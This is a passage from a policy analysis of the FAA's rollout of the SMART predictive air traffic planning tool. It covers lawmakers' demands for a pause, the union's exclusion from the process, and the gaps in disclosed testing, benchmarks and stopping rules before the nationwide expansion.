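The FAA and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, argue that SMART leaves the important decisions to people. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision", and Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI". According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the FAA said at the launch that SMART can't take control of an aircraft or replace a controller, and that facilities may "accept or pass on" its suggestions.

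This argument is right about who separates aircraft, and no public evidence contradicts it. A wrong recommendation from SMART is much less dangerous than a wrong clearance from the planner described in the scope statement. Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, made a similar point in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), and expected the tool to do little to ease the controller shortage.

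Airlines have publicly supported SMART. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes the head of United Airlines saying the tool could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather. At the hearing, Bedford said the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation stakeholders wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. That is a reasonable motive for a trial, but it does not show that the tool had met a standard for wider use.

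The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told WWNO that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on controllers. The union was complaining about the process and did not claim to have found a danger. But the process matters because controllers will probably be the first to notice if SMART changes the work of their sector in ways nobody planned, as URET did.

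Lawmakers have pressed the FAA three times. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published a letter of 9 October in which more than two dozen members asked for a pause. They asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put SMART into service and had completed a safety risk assessment, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked how the FAA records overrides, and what would count as success in a 90-day evaluation that they understood would come before nationwide use.

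Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the risk assessments, performance standards and arrangements for continuous monitoring. They also questioned the choice of crowded Washington airspace for the first trial. A quiet region would have been safer but would have had few overloads for SMART to predict. A busy region with fewer special constraints might have been a better compromise.

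Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, criticising what they called the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the validation data and for details of the backup if SMART failed, according to CNA. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment. Such retaliation would undermine any monitoring that depends on staff reporting problems.

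The lawmakers are mostly Democrats challenging a Republican administration's project, and some of their concerns are weaker than others. In the audit request, for example, they worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI, so it is unlikely to invent facts as a chatbot might, although its forecasts can still be wrong. But any sponsor should be able to answer most of the questions on testing, overrides and benchmarks before a trial starts.

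Answers from the FAA might satisfy some critics. On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, called for its immediate suspension. A conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Beyer still signed the October letter and asked the FAA to use controllers' feedback and independently verified tests to show that SMART was safe.

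### What the FAA has not disclosed and what it did not do

The lawmakers asked for answers to their latest letter by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond directly, and no written reply appears to be public as of 5 December. Bedford gave the fullest public response so far in testimony on 1 December, when he said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had embedded a safety officer in the project. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford named none.

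The FAA may have taken some steps that it has not described, so the table separates gaps in the public record from steps that the FAA appears to have left out.

| Step | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | No results, and no mention of a period of shadow operation | Undisclosed |
| Safety risk assessment | A safety officer works on the project, but the FAA has published no assessment | Undisclosed |
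| Benchmarks for expansion | Bedford named none when asked | Undisclosed, and perhaps never set |
| Record of accepted and rejected advice | The FAA reported 180 reroutes but no total | Undisclosed |
| Stopping rule | None | Undisclosed, and perhaps never set |
| Training and notice for front-line staff | Officials told Davis's outlet that training took place, while lawmakers heard that some staff had a few days' notice or none | Disputed |
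| Union involvement | None, by the union's account | Apparently not done |
| 90-day evaluation before nationwide use | The expansion came after 50 days, and validation continues | Not completed first |

The dispute over training may be partly about different people, since the specialists at the SMART centre could have had thorough training while controllers in the affected sectors had none. Officials also said that phased testing and assessments came before the expansion, but outsiders cannot tell what SMART had to achieve without the results.

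The expansion after 50 days is the clearest departure from a staged introduction. The 90-day figure comes from the lawmakers' letters, and the FAA may have understood the period differently. Even so, Bedford described SMART as still in validation, so the agency extended it to the whole country before finishing the evaluation. This probably added little immediate risk because local managers can reject SMART's advice, but doing the same with a planner that sent clearances would be dangerous.

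By 20 December, ninety days after the launch, the FAA could publish how many recommendations SMART made, what share facilities accepted, and how often sectors that received rerouted flights went over their limits. Infobae reports that Duffy expects to complete the rollout in spring 2027, so the agency still has time to set a pass mark and a stopping rule before SMART takes on more work.
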